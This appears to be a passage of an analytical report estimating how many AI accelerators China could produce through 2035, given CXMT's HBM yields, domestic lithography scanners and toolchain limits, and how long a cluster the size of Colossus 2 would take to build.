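The last row is a rough estimate for CXMT. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) assume that 70% of CXMT's 8-high HBM3 stacks survive assembly. If bonding causes all the losses, each bond succeeds 95.6% of the time. Switching to 12-high stacks would then reduce the total memory from each wafer by 16%, because each failed stack would waste more good dies. The real loss would probably be larger, because a slight tilt that is harmless after a few layers can be too much after twelve.

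Wang and colleagues think only about 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work, compared with 85–90% for mature DRAM of the same generation. At that yield, only about one in 4,400 8-high stacks of untested dies would contain eight good ones, so CXMT must test its dies before stacking them. Even if only 2% of the dies that passed the test were faulty, 15% of 8-high stacks and 22% of 12-high stacks would contain at least one bad die (own arithmetic).

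### From CXMT's wafers to Ascends

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT allocated about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers per month to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this allocation to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate how many accelerators Huawei could make with Chinese memory.

It treats these figures as rates that CXMT reaches only in December, and assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. The accelerators finished in 2026 therefore use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's monthly rate rose from zero in January 2025 and grew steadily between the year-end figures, it would start about 106,000 wafers in that period, compared with 360,000 if it ran at 30,000 a month for a whole year.

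Epoch AI also lowers Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon and other designers compete for it. XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and all of it goes to Huawei. This estimate uses the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which has four 8-high stacks, because CXMT is more likely to be able to make those than the 12-high stacks in the 144 GB version.

The rest of the calculation uses Wang and colleagues' yields, SK Hynix's HBM3 density and an 80% packaging yield (own arithmetic). A 24 GB stack needs eight 24-gigabit dies. Each die is about 150 square millimetres, so about 417 fit on a wafer.

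Stacks per wafer: 417 ÷ 8 × 0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 12.8

CXMT's stacks: 106,000 × 12.8 ≈ 1.35 million

Huawei's supply, including XMC: 1.35 million × (0.75 + 0.10) ≈ 1.15 million

950DTs: 1.15 million ÷ 4 × 0.8 ≈ 230,000

Epoch AI's own estimate is 240,000. The next table extends the calculation to 2028 with the same yields and the same chip (own arithmetic).

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers used in that year's accelerators | 106,000 | 385,000 | 726,000 |
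| Working stacks from CXMT and XMC | 1.5 million | 5.4 million | 10.2 million |
| 950DTs from Huawei's share | 230,000 | 790,000 | 1.4 million |
| 950DTs if all the HBM went into them | 300,000 | 1.1 million | 2.0 million |

Huawei will have replaced the 950DT by 2028, so the later columns measure memory supply, not expected sales. Yields should also improve by then, as Epoch AI expects.

The five-month lag may be too short. In its data on chip components, Epoch AI assumes that HBM enters the package about eight weeks before the accelerator ships. That leaves three months to make and stack the DRAM, but SEMI says large fabs take four months on average to make the wafer alone. A seven-month lag would reduce the 2026 figure by 28% (own arithmetic).

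Other estimates for 2026 vary widely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. This fits the calculation above, because 106,000 wafers would yield about 2.1 million of the 910C's 16 GB stacks, which use smaller dies. But the agreement is weak evidence, because SemiAnalysis produced both the stack estimate and the wafer figures.

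Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, estimate about 7 million units from all Chinese makers, enough for 600,000 accelerators. They call the units dies, but their conversion to accelerators works only if they mean whole stacks. At CXMT's yields, 7 million 16 GB stacks would take about 357,000 wafers, which is what CXMT would process if it had run at 30,000 a month since January (own arithmetic). Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) reports that CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, twice Wang and colleagues' figure. The lower figure has better support because Wang and colleagues checked it against CXMT's stock-market filings. Ordinary memory brought in about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025.

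### What CXMT was making in late 2026

In August 2026, *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* (The Information) reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* (Tom's Hardware) described this as risk production, a trial stage before full approval, and said mass production could follow in 2027.

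The first yield figures came on 28 October, when Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields, sources say* (2026) cited two people who put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. The company had sent several Chinese chip designers samples, including a version modified to improve yield.

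The reported range is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues assumed for HBM3, an easier product. The 2026 calculation gives Huawei about 190,000 950DTs at a 20% yield and about 280,000 at 30% (own arithmetic). But the sources may have meant the yield of individual dies, in which case only 14–21% of the potential stacks would work after a 30% loss in assembly.

The timing is a bigger problem for Huawei than the yield. The 950DT needs memory at least as fast as HBM3, and in June CXMT was still struggling to supply 8-high HBM3 reliably. Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3. If the main supply is HBM3E that only enters limited production around December, most of the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expected in 2026 will probably be delayed until 2027.

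CXMT's memory may also be too slow. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. To reach 4 terabytes per second, the 950DT needs 1 terabyte per second from each of its four stacks, but standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8. Huawei and CXMT are developing a custom design that could close this gap, according to Wang and colleagues.

### Could China expand faster?

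CXMT has far more DRAM capacity than it uses for HBM. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* cites a forecast that CXMT's capacity will reach about 350,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026, and Wang and colleagues give the same number. If CXMT used half of that capacity for HBM, it could make about 27 million stacks a year even at a 25% yield, enough for more than 5 million 950DTs (own arithmetic).

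CXMT would first need many more tools for making vias and bumps, and it has little commercial reason to buy them. Ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, and a worldwide shortage has made it extremely profitable. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Its prospectus describes 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) of planned investment without mentioning HBM.

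The Chinese government has other priorities, and Wang and colleagues already assume in their forecast that it will push CXMT to make more HBM. Customers are also pushing for more HBM. Reuters reports that smuggled HBM can cost several times the normal price, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. In a crisis, the state could order a much larger shift from ordinary memory to HBM, but the new lines would take time to equip and would still have poor yields.

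XMC adds little HBM capacity for now. It makes HBM wafers for Huawei, and SJSemi packages them, but in August 2025 Patel, Xie and Bennett described the two companies' capacity as suitable only for research and development. The government is reportedly pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with XMC and two other memory makers, JHICC and Swaysure. Epoch AI thinks that with help from these three, China could have at most 600,000 wafers per month for HBM by the end of 2030, about 18 times its estimate for the end of 2026.

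These forecasts assume that CXMT can keep buying foreign tools. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis concluding that CXMT's stockpile will support HBM production only through 2026 or 2027. If CXMT stayed at 55,000 wafers per month after 2027, its 2028 supply would be only 13% lower (own arithmetic), because most of that year's accelerators use wafers it would have started anyway. The loss would be much larger in later years.

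### Which steps can Chinese tools perform?

All of CXMT's HBM production relies on foreign tools, including scanners from ASML and other equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. The table gives our assessment of how far Chinese tools could replace imported ones.

| Step | Chinese replacement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Printing the DRAM | Not yet | Fabs are still validating China's immersion scanners |
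| Depositing the DRAM's films | Partly | The capacitors need atomic layer deposition, where China is weak |
| Etching the vias | Probably | AMEC and Naura make strong etching tools |
| Filling the vias | Partly | Chinese deposition tools exist, but there is no public evidence of their use for HBM |
| Grinding and polishing | Mostly for polishing, unclear for grinding | Hwatsing is strong in polishing, while Japan's DISCO leads in grinding |
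| Bonding the stack | Unclear | Naura's new bonder joins bare copper pads, but today's HBM uses solder bumps |
| Inspection | Little | Foreign companies dominate |

CXMT can still import most of the tools it needs for assembly, so it has limited reason to try Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI, US controls do not cover temporary bonders, dicing machines or the main inspection tools for stacked dies. The controls do restrict American via-etching tools, but Tokyo Electron can sell its own. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity for vias and stacking, so they could still do this work if controls targeted only CXMT.

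Even the market leader, SK Hynix, depends heavily on its toolmakers. Hanmi, a Korean company, had supplied all of SK Hynix's bonding machines for HBM until SK Hynix placed a large order with a competitor. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service teams. Patel, Xie and Bennett thought SK Hynix could not have shipped its main products within months, if not weeks. SK Hynix then placed a small order with Hanmi, and Hanmi resumed service. CXMT may cope better with a loss of service on older bonders, which Patel and colleagues say it can run slowly at little extra cost.

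Scanners are the hardest tools to replace, and CXMT will compete with logic fabs for Aishengna's first machines. The finest lines in CXMT's DRAM are much thinner than the 36nm limit of a single exposure, so they need multipatterning and accurate overlay, as 7nm logic does.

The number of immersion exposures in CXMT's process is not public, so this rough comparison assumes ten per wafer. The previous section estimated that a logic wafer from a domestic line might supply 9 accelerators before packaging. These would need 36 HBM stacks, or 2.8 memory wafers at CXMT's current yields. Memory would then take 28 exposures for every 40 that go to logic, or about 41% of all scanner time (own arithmetic). Lower HBM yields on domestic tools would raise that share.

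China could start with coarser DRAM that a 28nm-class scanner can print in one exposure. A standard DRAM cell has an area of 6F², where F is the width of the finest lines. A cell at F = 38nm takes up 5.6 times as much area as one at 16nm, roughly CXMT's current generation. An 8-high stack of the same size would therefore hold about 4 GB instead of 24 GB (own arithmetic). Four such stacks could hold only a small AI model, so Huawei would have to spread a large one over many more chips.

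### Replacing HBM with low-power memory

The Ascend 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which needs no through-silicon vias or HBM bonders. The chip has 128 GB of it, but its memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second is 60% less than the 950DT's.

How much this matters depends on the task. When a language model processes a prompt, it can work on thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the model's weights from memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage. Writing the answer is slower because the chip has to read the weights again for each token. For a model with 100 GB of weights, the 950PR could generate at most 16 tokens per second for a single user, and the 950DT at most 40 (own calculation).

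Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read the weights once to produce a token for each of them. But the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. Huawei could use 950PRs to process prompts and 950DTs to generate responses.

Training includes both kinds of work. Early training on existing text resembles prompt processing, since the model handles many tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, so slow memory limits the speed of training. Patel and colleagues therefore consider LPDDR unsuitable for training leading models with modern reinforcement learning, or for serving them on a large scale.

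That seems too strong for the 950PR, because its arithmetic is slow too. At FP8 it can do 625 operations for each byte it reads, compared with 591 for the H100 and 250 for the 950DT. Two 950PRs, which count as about one H100-equivalent, have nearly the same combined bandwidth as an H100 (own arithmetic). Their main disadvantage is that the work is split between twice as many chips, which spend more time communicating.

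LPDDR also uses far fewer wafers. At the density of SK Hynix's DDR4 and an 80% yield, one wafer would hold about 1,900 GB. If a fifth of the packages failed, the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would need about 64,000 wafers, less than 2% of CXMT's capacity for the year. The memory in each 950PR takes less than a quarter as much wafer area as the memory in a 96 GB 950DT (own arithmetic).

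Huawei's published roadmap through 2029 shows no further chips with LPDDR. Huawei could change its plans if HBM remained scarce, and it would have a particularly strong reason to use LPDDR if its chips came from an all-domestic line. Assuming ten exposures per memory wafer, as before, the switch would cut memory's share of scanner time from about 41% to 13% (own arithmetic). The supply of logic dies, rather than memory, would then probably limit the number of accelerators.

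## What total output do these limits allow?

Chinese lines that use only Chinese-assembled tools will probably make no 7nm-class accelerators in 2027 or 2030, and about 400,000 H100-equivalents' worth in 2033. Output from a fully domestic toolchain will probably be zero in all three years. Lines with imported tools could make about 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and 5 million in 2030 if export rules stay roughly as they are. These are our estimates, and the tables below give the inputs.

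### An upper bound from 25 scanners

Suppose that all 25 immersion scanners Aishengna plans to build in 2026 and 2027 work, that each processes 1,250 7nm-class wafers a month (slightly more than the 1,200 estimated earlier), and that each wafer gives 25 accelerators of 0.5 H100-equivalents:

25 × 1,250 × 12 × 25 × 0.5 ≈ 4.7 million H100-equivalents a year

That would be more than five times Huawei's expected output in 2026. The next table replaces the generous assumptions one at a time, and each row keeps the changes above it (own arithmetic).

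| Change | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.7 million |
| 80% of packages work | 3.8 million |
| A new domestic line yields 9 accelerators per wafer before packaging, not 25 | 1.35 million |
| The scanners' tracks are available 80% of the time | 1.1 million |
| CXMT takes a third of the scanners | 720,000 |
| Phones and other products take two-thirds of the logic wafers | 240,000 |
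| The scanners and tracks are good enough only for 28nm | 0 |

The table divides the scanners equally among SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. CXMT has a strong reason to want its share, even if the machines are slow, because according to James, contract prices for DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. The calculation includes Hua Hong's third because the company is licensing SMIC's 7nm processes. If Hua Hong used its scanners for older chips instead, the 240,000 would fall to 120,000.

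The allowance for phones and other products follows Patel and colleagues. In their baseline, Ascend dies get at most 20,000 wafers a month, which is a third of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026.

The last row matters most. Aishengna's first machines and Kingsemi's tracks are both 28nm-class, although James reports that Kingsemi is working towards 14nm. Either limit alone reduces 7nm output on domestic tools to zero.

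### Inputs for lines with imported tools

Foreign-tool output is the smaller of two supplies:

logic supply = logic wafers for AI chips × H100-equivalents per wafer

memory supply = HBM wafers × H100-equivalents per HBM wafer + accelerators with low-power memory

The table gives low, middle and high values in that order. It covers all Chinese designers, not just Huawei, and leaves out smuggled and stockpiled memory.

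| Input | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic capacity, wafers per month | 60,000 / 80,000 / 120,000 | 30,000 / 140,000 / 240,000 | 10,000 / 200,000 / 360,000 |
| Share used for AI chips | 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 |
| H100-equivalents per logic wafer, after packaging | 6 / 10 / 16 | 6 / 10 / 16 | 6 / 10 / 16 |
| HBM wafers per year | 210,000 / 420,000 / 840,000 | 360,000 / 2.0m / 4.5m | 120,000 / 3.7m / 7.2m |
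| H100-equivalents per HBM wafer | 1.3 / 1.3 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 2.6 / 3.9 | 1.3 / 2.6 / 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents with low-power memory | 0.19m / 0.38m / 0.75m | 0 | 0 |
| **Logic supply, H100-equivalents** | 1.4m / 3.2m / 11.5m | 0.7m / 5.6m / 23m | 0.2m / 8.0m / 35m |
| **Memory supply, H100-equivalents** | 0.5m / 0.9m / 1.8m | 0.5m / 5.2m / 18m | 0.2m / 9.6m / 28m |

The middle case assumes that China can keep importing tools. Logic capacity starts at the 80,000 wafers per month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027 and keeps growing by 20,000 wafers per month each year. CXMT's HBM capacity follows the forecast described earlier through 2028, then keeps growing at its 2028 rate of 45,000 wafers per month each year. A lack of money is unlikely to prevent this growth. TrendForce reports that Goldman Sachs expects spending on chipmaking equipment in China to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026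 to $60.7 billion in 2028.

The low case assumes a ban on sales and servicing from 2028. Logic capacity falls to half its 2027 level by 2030 and keeps shrinking. HBM production also starts late, with half as many wafers in 2027 as in the middle case. The high case adds Huawei's own fabs to SMIC's capacity and uses Epoch AI's optimistic assumption that Chinese memory makers reach 600,000 HBM wafers per month by the end of 2030.

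The yield inputs cover most of the public estimates. Six H100-equivalents per wafer corresponds to a yield of about 20% for the Ascend 950's dies. Wccftech, citing CSIS, reports that yield for SMIC's 7nm process but doesn't give a die size. Sixteen H100-equivalents per wafer corresponds to 0.14 defects per square centimetre, which James says is SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC. That is about double the density on TSMC's comparable lines, and it matches the density implied by the 40% yield reported for the 910C.

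At present yields, an HBM wafer supports about 1.3 H100-equivalents. The middle case assumes this doubles by 2030 as yields improve and chips do more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 already implies about 1.8 (this report's calculation). The estimates exclude low-power memory after 2027 because Huawei's roadmap includes no new chips that use it.

### Inputs for lines with only Chinese tools

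Output from domestic tools has to be calculated differently because the same scarce scanners must print both logic and memory. An accelerator is useless without memory, so the best plan is to split scanner time to make just enough memory for the logic chips.

A new Chinese scanner and track can make about 460,000 exposures a year (960 wafers × 40 exposures × 12 months). Each logic wafer needs 40 exposures, and the HBM for its accelerators needs about 28 more:

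460,000 ÷ 68 × 3.5 ≈ 24,000 H100-equivalents per scanner per year

The high case assumes that after three years of 7nm production, logic yields reach SMIC's present level, HBM yields double, and the tracks no longer slow the scanners. Each scanner would then support production of about 73,000 H100-equivalents a year (own calculation).

| Input | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of working scanners fit for 7nm | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 27 | 0 / 52 / 270 |
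| Share of their time for AI chips and their memory | 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/2 |
| H100-equivalents per scanner per year | – | 24,000 (high case only) | 24,000 in the middle case, 73,000 in the high case |

Each year's scanner number is the average of the counts at the start and end of that year, with the three paths extended to 2033 at the same rates. The calculation ignores the months between exposing a wafer and shipping an accelerator, so output in the first year of production is slightly too high. It also assumes that tracks, inspection tools and deposition tools are ready for 7nm as soon as the scanners are.

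The estimate for fully domestic output assumes that Chinese parts and materials reach each stage three years after machines with some imported parts do. The proposal for a fully domestic 7nm trial line by 2030 is more ambitious, but a trial line with two scanners would make at most about 50,000 H100-equivalents a year (own arithmetic).

### Results

The table shows annual output in millions of H100-equivalents (own arithmetic).

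| Category | Case | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-tool | Low | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| | Middle | 0.9 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| | High | 1.8 | 18 | 28 |
| Domestic-tool | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| | High | 0 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Fully domestic | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | High | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The high cases are much less likely than the middle ones because they require almost everything to go well. To reach the domestic-tool figure of 10 million in 2033, for example, China would have to build 120 immersion scanners in 2032, nearly as many as ASML now ships in a year, and match SMIC's current yields on them.

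In 2027, memory limits output made with foreign tools in every case. By 2030 the supplies of memory and logic are nearly equal in the middle case, and in 2033 logic becomes the limit.

Under a servicing ban, with the low case for imported tools and the middle case for Chinese ones, total output in 2033 would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than the 900,000 in the middle case for 2027, because Chinese tools would have replaced only part of the output lost to the ban. A government that prioritized AI could give accelerators all of the 7nm scanners' time instead of a third, which would raise output from Chinese tools from 400,000 to 1.2 million.

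### How published estimates compare

We found no published estimate of China's AI chip output on domestic tools alone. The closest is a qualitative judgement in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* by the consultancy Capstone, which expects that an effectively enforced worldwide ban on exports of immersion lithography tools would cripple China's ability to make leading-edge logic at scale. That fits the low case.

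Estimates of present production are easier to find. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a median and a high case for Huawei. The median starts from the top of the public estimates for 2025, and the high case is double the median. The table converts these and other forecasts to H100-equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.8, a 910B as 0.4 and a 950 as 0.5 (own conversions, except for Epoch AI's figures). The production in all these forecasts relies on imported tools, and most of the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 also include imported dies or memory.

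| Source | Year and condition | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | 0.16 million if all were 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | 0.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 0.2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026, unlimited HBM | Over 5 million | Over 4 million |
| McGuire | 2026, median to high | 1–2 million | 0.65–1.3 million |
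| Epoch AI | 2026, all memory sources | 1.5 million | 0.88 million |
| McGuire | 2027, median to high | 2–4 million | 1–2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2028, Chinese HBM only | – | About 1 million |
| Epoch AI | 2030, optimistic expansion | – | 12–18 million |

Much of the disagreement is about memory. Patel and colleagues' two forecasts for 2026 assume the same logic capacity but differ by a factor of about 17. Epoch AI's estimate falls between them because it includes stockpiled HBM, smuggled HBM and the 950PR's low-power memory. Citing J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis, Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* puts Huawei and Cambricon's combined 2026 output at over a million accelerators, but notes that limited HBM and fab capacity could keep them from reaching it.

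Some estimates differ because analysts count different things. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. At two dies each, that is enough for 800,000 accelerators, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million. Mistakes in dates can also spread. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for 200,000 to 300,000 finished Huawei chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues give a similar range for 2026.

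Estimates based on scanners alone are much higher. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, each with a theoretical limit of 2.4 million passes a year. It concludes that these scanners could sustain production of several million 7nm-class wafers. The limit assumes a scanner never stops. At 40 exposures per wafer, it equals 5,000 wafers a month per machine, compared with the 2,900 estimated earlier. Even at 2,900, the 90 machines could process about 3.1 million wafers a year, enough logic for about 31 million H100-equivalents at SMIC's present yields (own arithmetic).

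China makes far fewer than that, partly because memory and older chips use many of the scanners, and partly because 7nm wafers need many other tools. But the comparison shows that imported scanners do not limit output from foreign tools today.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 has the opposite weakness, because it starts from memory supply and logic could easily become the limit first. Making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents at 10 per wafer would take 100,000 to 150,000 logic wafers a month for Huawei alone. At the high case's yields, it would still take about 63,000 to 94,000 (own arithmetic). SMIC's forecast capacity for all advanced products in 2027 is 80,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI calls its forecast one rough scenario. It depends on an Ascend 980 whose specifications Huawei has not published, and on China producing 2 million DRAM wafers a month, although some analysts expect 1.4 million.

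Forecasters also disagree about whether Chinese supply will meet demand. Bernstein expects Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and capacity to exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Forkast and Wccftech. McGuire expects the shortage to get worse because demand for compute is growing faster than Huawei's output, and the Institute for Progress also thinks Huawei's peak production will fall well short of demand. These forecasts may use different definitions of demand. A Chinese company's planned purchases at current prices could be far smaller than the compute it would need to match American rivals. Converting Bernstein's percentages into H100-equivalents would require a separate forecast of the market's size.

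*중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the new scanners to have a limited short-term effect because there are few of them and yields are uncertain. The article also mentions forecasts that China will struggle to mass-produce HBM3 or HBM3E within two to three years. If those forecasts are right, foreign-tool output in 2027 will be closer to the low case of 0.5 million than the middle case of 0.9 million.

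### Compared with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. The upper bound for 25 Chinese scanners, 4.7 million, is about a fifth of Nvidia's expected 2026 output. The middle case for domestic tools in 2033, 0.4 million, is less than 2% of that output. The high case, 10 million, is about a tenth of what Nvidia might ship five years earlier (own arithmetic).

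In the middle case, output made with foreign tools reaches 5.2 million in 2030, about 5% of Nvidia's forecast for 2028. More memory alone would not close this gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it received from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

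The ratio also depends on how analysts measure performance. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States will make 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling, depending on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are counted at their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output from Chinese HBM in 2028 will be about 1% of Nvidia's measured by arithmetic, but 3.2% measured by total memory bandwidth. H100-equivalents therefore somewhat understate what Chinese chips can do in work limited by bandwidth.

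### Which input matters most?

The middle case for domestic tools in 2033 gives 0.4 million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic). The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Middle value | Worse value → output | Better value → output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year China builds the first scanners fit for 7nm | 2030 | 2032 → 0 | 2028 → 0.7 million |
| Year the other tools are ready for 7nm | 2032 | 2034 → 0 | 2030 → 0.4 million |
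| Share of scanner time for AI | 1/3 | 1/6 → 0.2 million | All → 1.2 million |
| Defects per square centimetre | 0.5 | 1.0 → 0.1 million | 0.26 → 0.7 million |
| Number of scanners built | 155 by the end of 2031 | Half → 0.2 million | Double → 0.8 million |
| 7nm wafers per scanner per month | 960 | 530 → 0.2 million | 1,200 → 0.5 million |
| Type of memory | HBM | – | Low-power memory → 0.6 million |

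Adding scanners does not raise 7nm output until the machines are accurate enough to make 7nm chips. In the middle case, China has 28 working immersion scanners at the end of 2030, but even 280 would make no 7nm chips on an all-domestic line. Once the scanners are accurate enough, output rises in proportion to their number. The largest gain would then come from a political choice to give AI all of the scanners' time, which would triple output without any new machines.

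Defects limit output less than the table suggests, because splitting the 950's logic into four smaller dies would raise output at 1.0 defects per square centimetre to roughly the table's middle level.

Scanners fit only for 28nm can still increase the output of foreign tools by taking over the coarser layers of 7nm wafers from ASML's machines. In 2027 this would add few accelerators because memory limits production, but it would matter more after a servicing ban.

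China could also make slower AI chips at 28nm, but the zeros in the results table don't count them. A Chinese scanner can process more than six times as many 28nm wafers as 7nm ones, and yields should be better. Suppose a 28nm accelerator had as much silicon as the 950 but ran at a tenth of its speed, and each wafer gave 20 accelerators after packaging. China could then use a third of the middle path's scanner time in 2030 to make enough logic for about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year.

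But that would take about 10 million accelerators, nearly seven times as many as Huawei is expected to make in 2026 (own arithmetic, with an assumed speed). Packaging, powering and connecting them would be a huge task, and they would also need memory made on Chinese tools. Huawei's roadmap includes no such chip, but a government cut off from imported tools might consider one for work that can easily be split among many slow processors.

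## How many years would a frontier-scale cluster take?

On the middle path, a project that received every accelerator from lines with only Chinese-assembled tools would match today's largest AI cluster by early 2035. That is about eight years away, and those lines would make no chips for the first five. A project that received a tenth of the output would reach that size in about 2041.

### The largest clusters today

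SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI put it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (1.02 million) and the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic (818,000). These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's August profile of the Memphis site, *Colossus 2*, gave 1.11 million, only 18 months after land clearing began.

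These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The database covers roughly 46% of the world's AI compute, so it could be missing a large site, though Epoch prioritizes the biggest ones.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

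### Turning annual output into a stock

A cluster grows by each year's new chips and shrinks as old ones fail or become too costly to run:

stock at year's end = last year's stock × (1 − f) + new output − surviving chips that reach the end of their service life

Here f is the share of chips that fail for good each year. If output grows at a steady rate g from a first-year level P, the stock after n years, before any chips reach retirement, is:

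stock = P × [(1 + g)ⁿ − (1 − f)ⁿ] ÷ (g + f)

The calculations below assume that 5% of chips fail each year and that operators retire the rest after six years. There is no reliable public data on how often Ascend chips fail or how long they stay in service.

On the middle path for domestic tools, output is about 130,000 H100-equivalents in 2032, 420,000 in 2033, 770,000 in 2034 and 1.18 million in 2035. The stock grows as follows (own arithmetic):

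End of 2033: 130,000 × 0.95 + 420,000 ≈ 540,000

End of 2034: 540,000 × 0.95 + 770,000 ≈ 1.28 million

End of 2035: 1.28 million × 0.95 + 1.18 million ≈ 2.4 million

The failure rate has little effect on the date while output is rising this fast. If 20% of chips failed each year instead of 5%, the stock would still pass Colossus 2's present size in 2035.

Losses matter more when output is flat, because the stock of chips stops growing once losses equal production. With the assumptions above, that happens when the stock reaches about 5.3 years' worth of output. A trial line with two Chinese scanners would make at most 50,000 H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, filling a cluster of 100,000 would take just over two years, and the stock would level off at about 265,000, never reaching a million (own arithmetic).

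### When would China reach each size?

The table gives the year in which the chips made after 2026 would together reach each cluster size. The first date in each cell is for a project that gets all the output, and the second is for one that gets a tenth. The dates are based on the previous section's output cases, with the years between filled in. The middle path for Chinese scanners is extended beyond 2033 at the same pace, with no further gains in yield (own arithmetic).

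| Category and case | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 1.475 million (Colossus 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-tool, low | 2027 / 2027 | 2027 / 2029 | 2029 / never | 2030 / never |
| Foreign-tool, middle | 2027 / 2027 | 2027 / 2028 | 2028 / 2030 | 2028 / 2031 |
| Foreign-tool, high | 2027 / 2027 | 2027 / 2027 | 2027 / 2029 | 2027 / 2030 |
| Domestic-tool, low | After 2033 | After 2033 | After 2033 | After 2033 |
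| Domestic-tool, middle | 2032 / 2032 | 2032 / 2034 | 2034 / 2039 | 2035 / 2041 |
| Domestic-tool, high | 2030 / 2030 | 2030 / 2031 | 2031 / 2033 | 2031 / 2033 |
| Fully domestic, low | After 2036 | After 2036 | After 2036 | After 2036 |
| Fully domestic, middle | 2035 / 2035 | 2035 / 2037 | 2037 / 2042 | 2038 / 2044 |
| Fully domestic, high | 2033 / 2033 | 2033 / 2034 | 2034 / 2036 | 2034 / 2036 |

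Installing the chips adds time. Cottier and Bye allow four months between sale and deployment, which would push some of these dates into the next year.

For the smaller clusters, almost all the wait is for the domestic tools to be ready. In the middle case, domestic lines make enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents within months of starting, and enough for 100,000 within their first year. A two-year slip in the scanner programme would therefore delay a small cluster far more than halving the number of scanners would.

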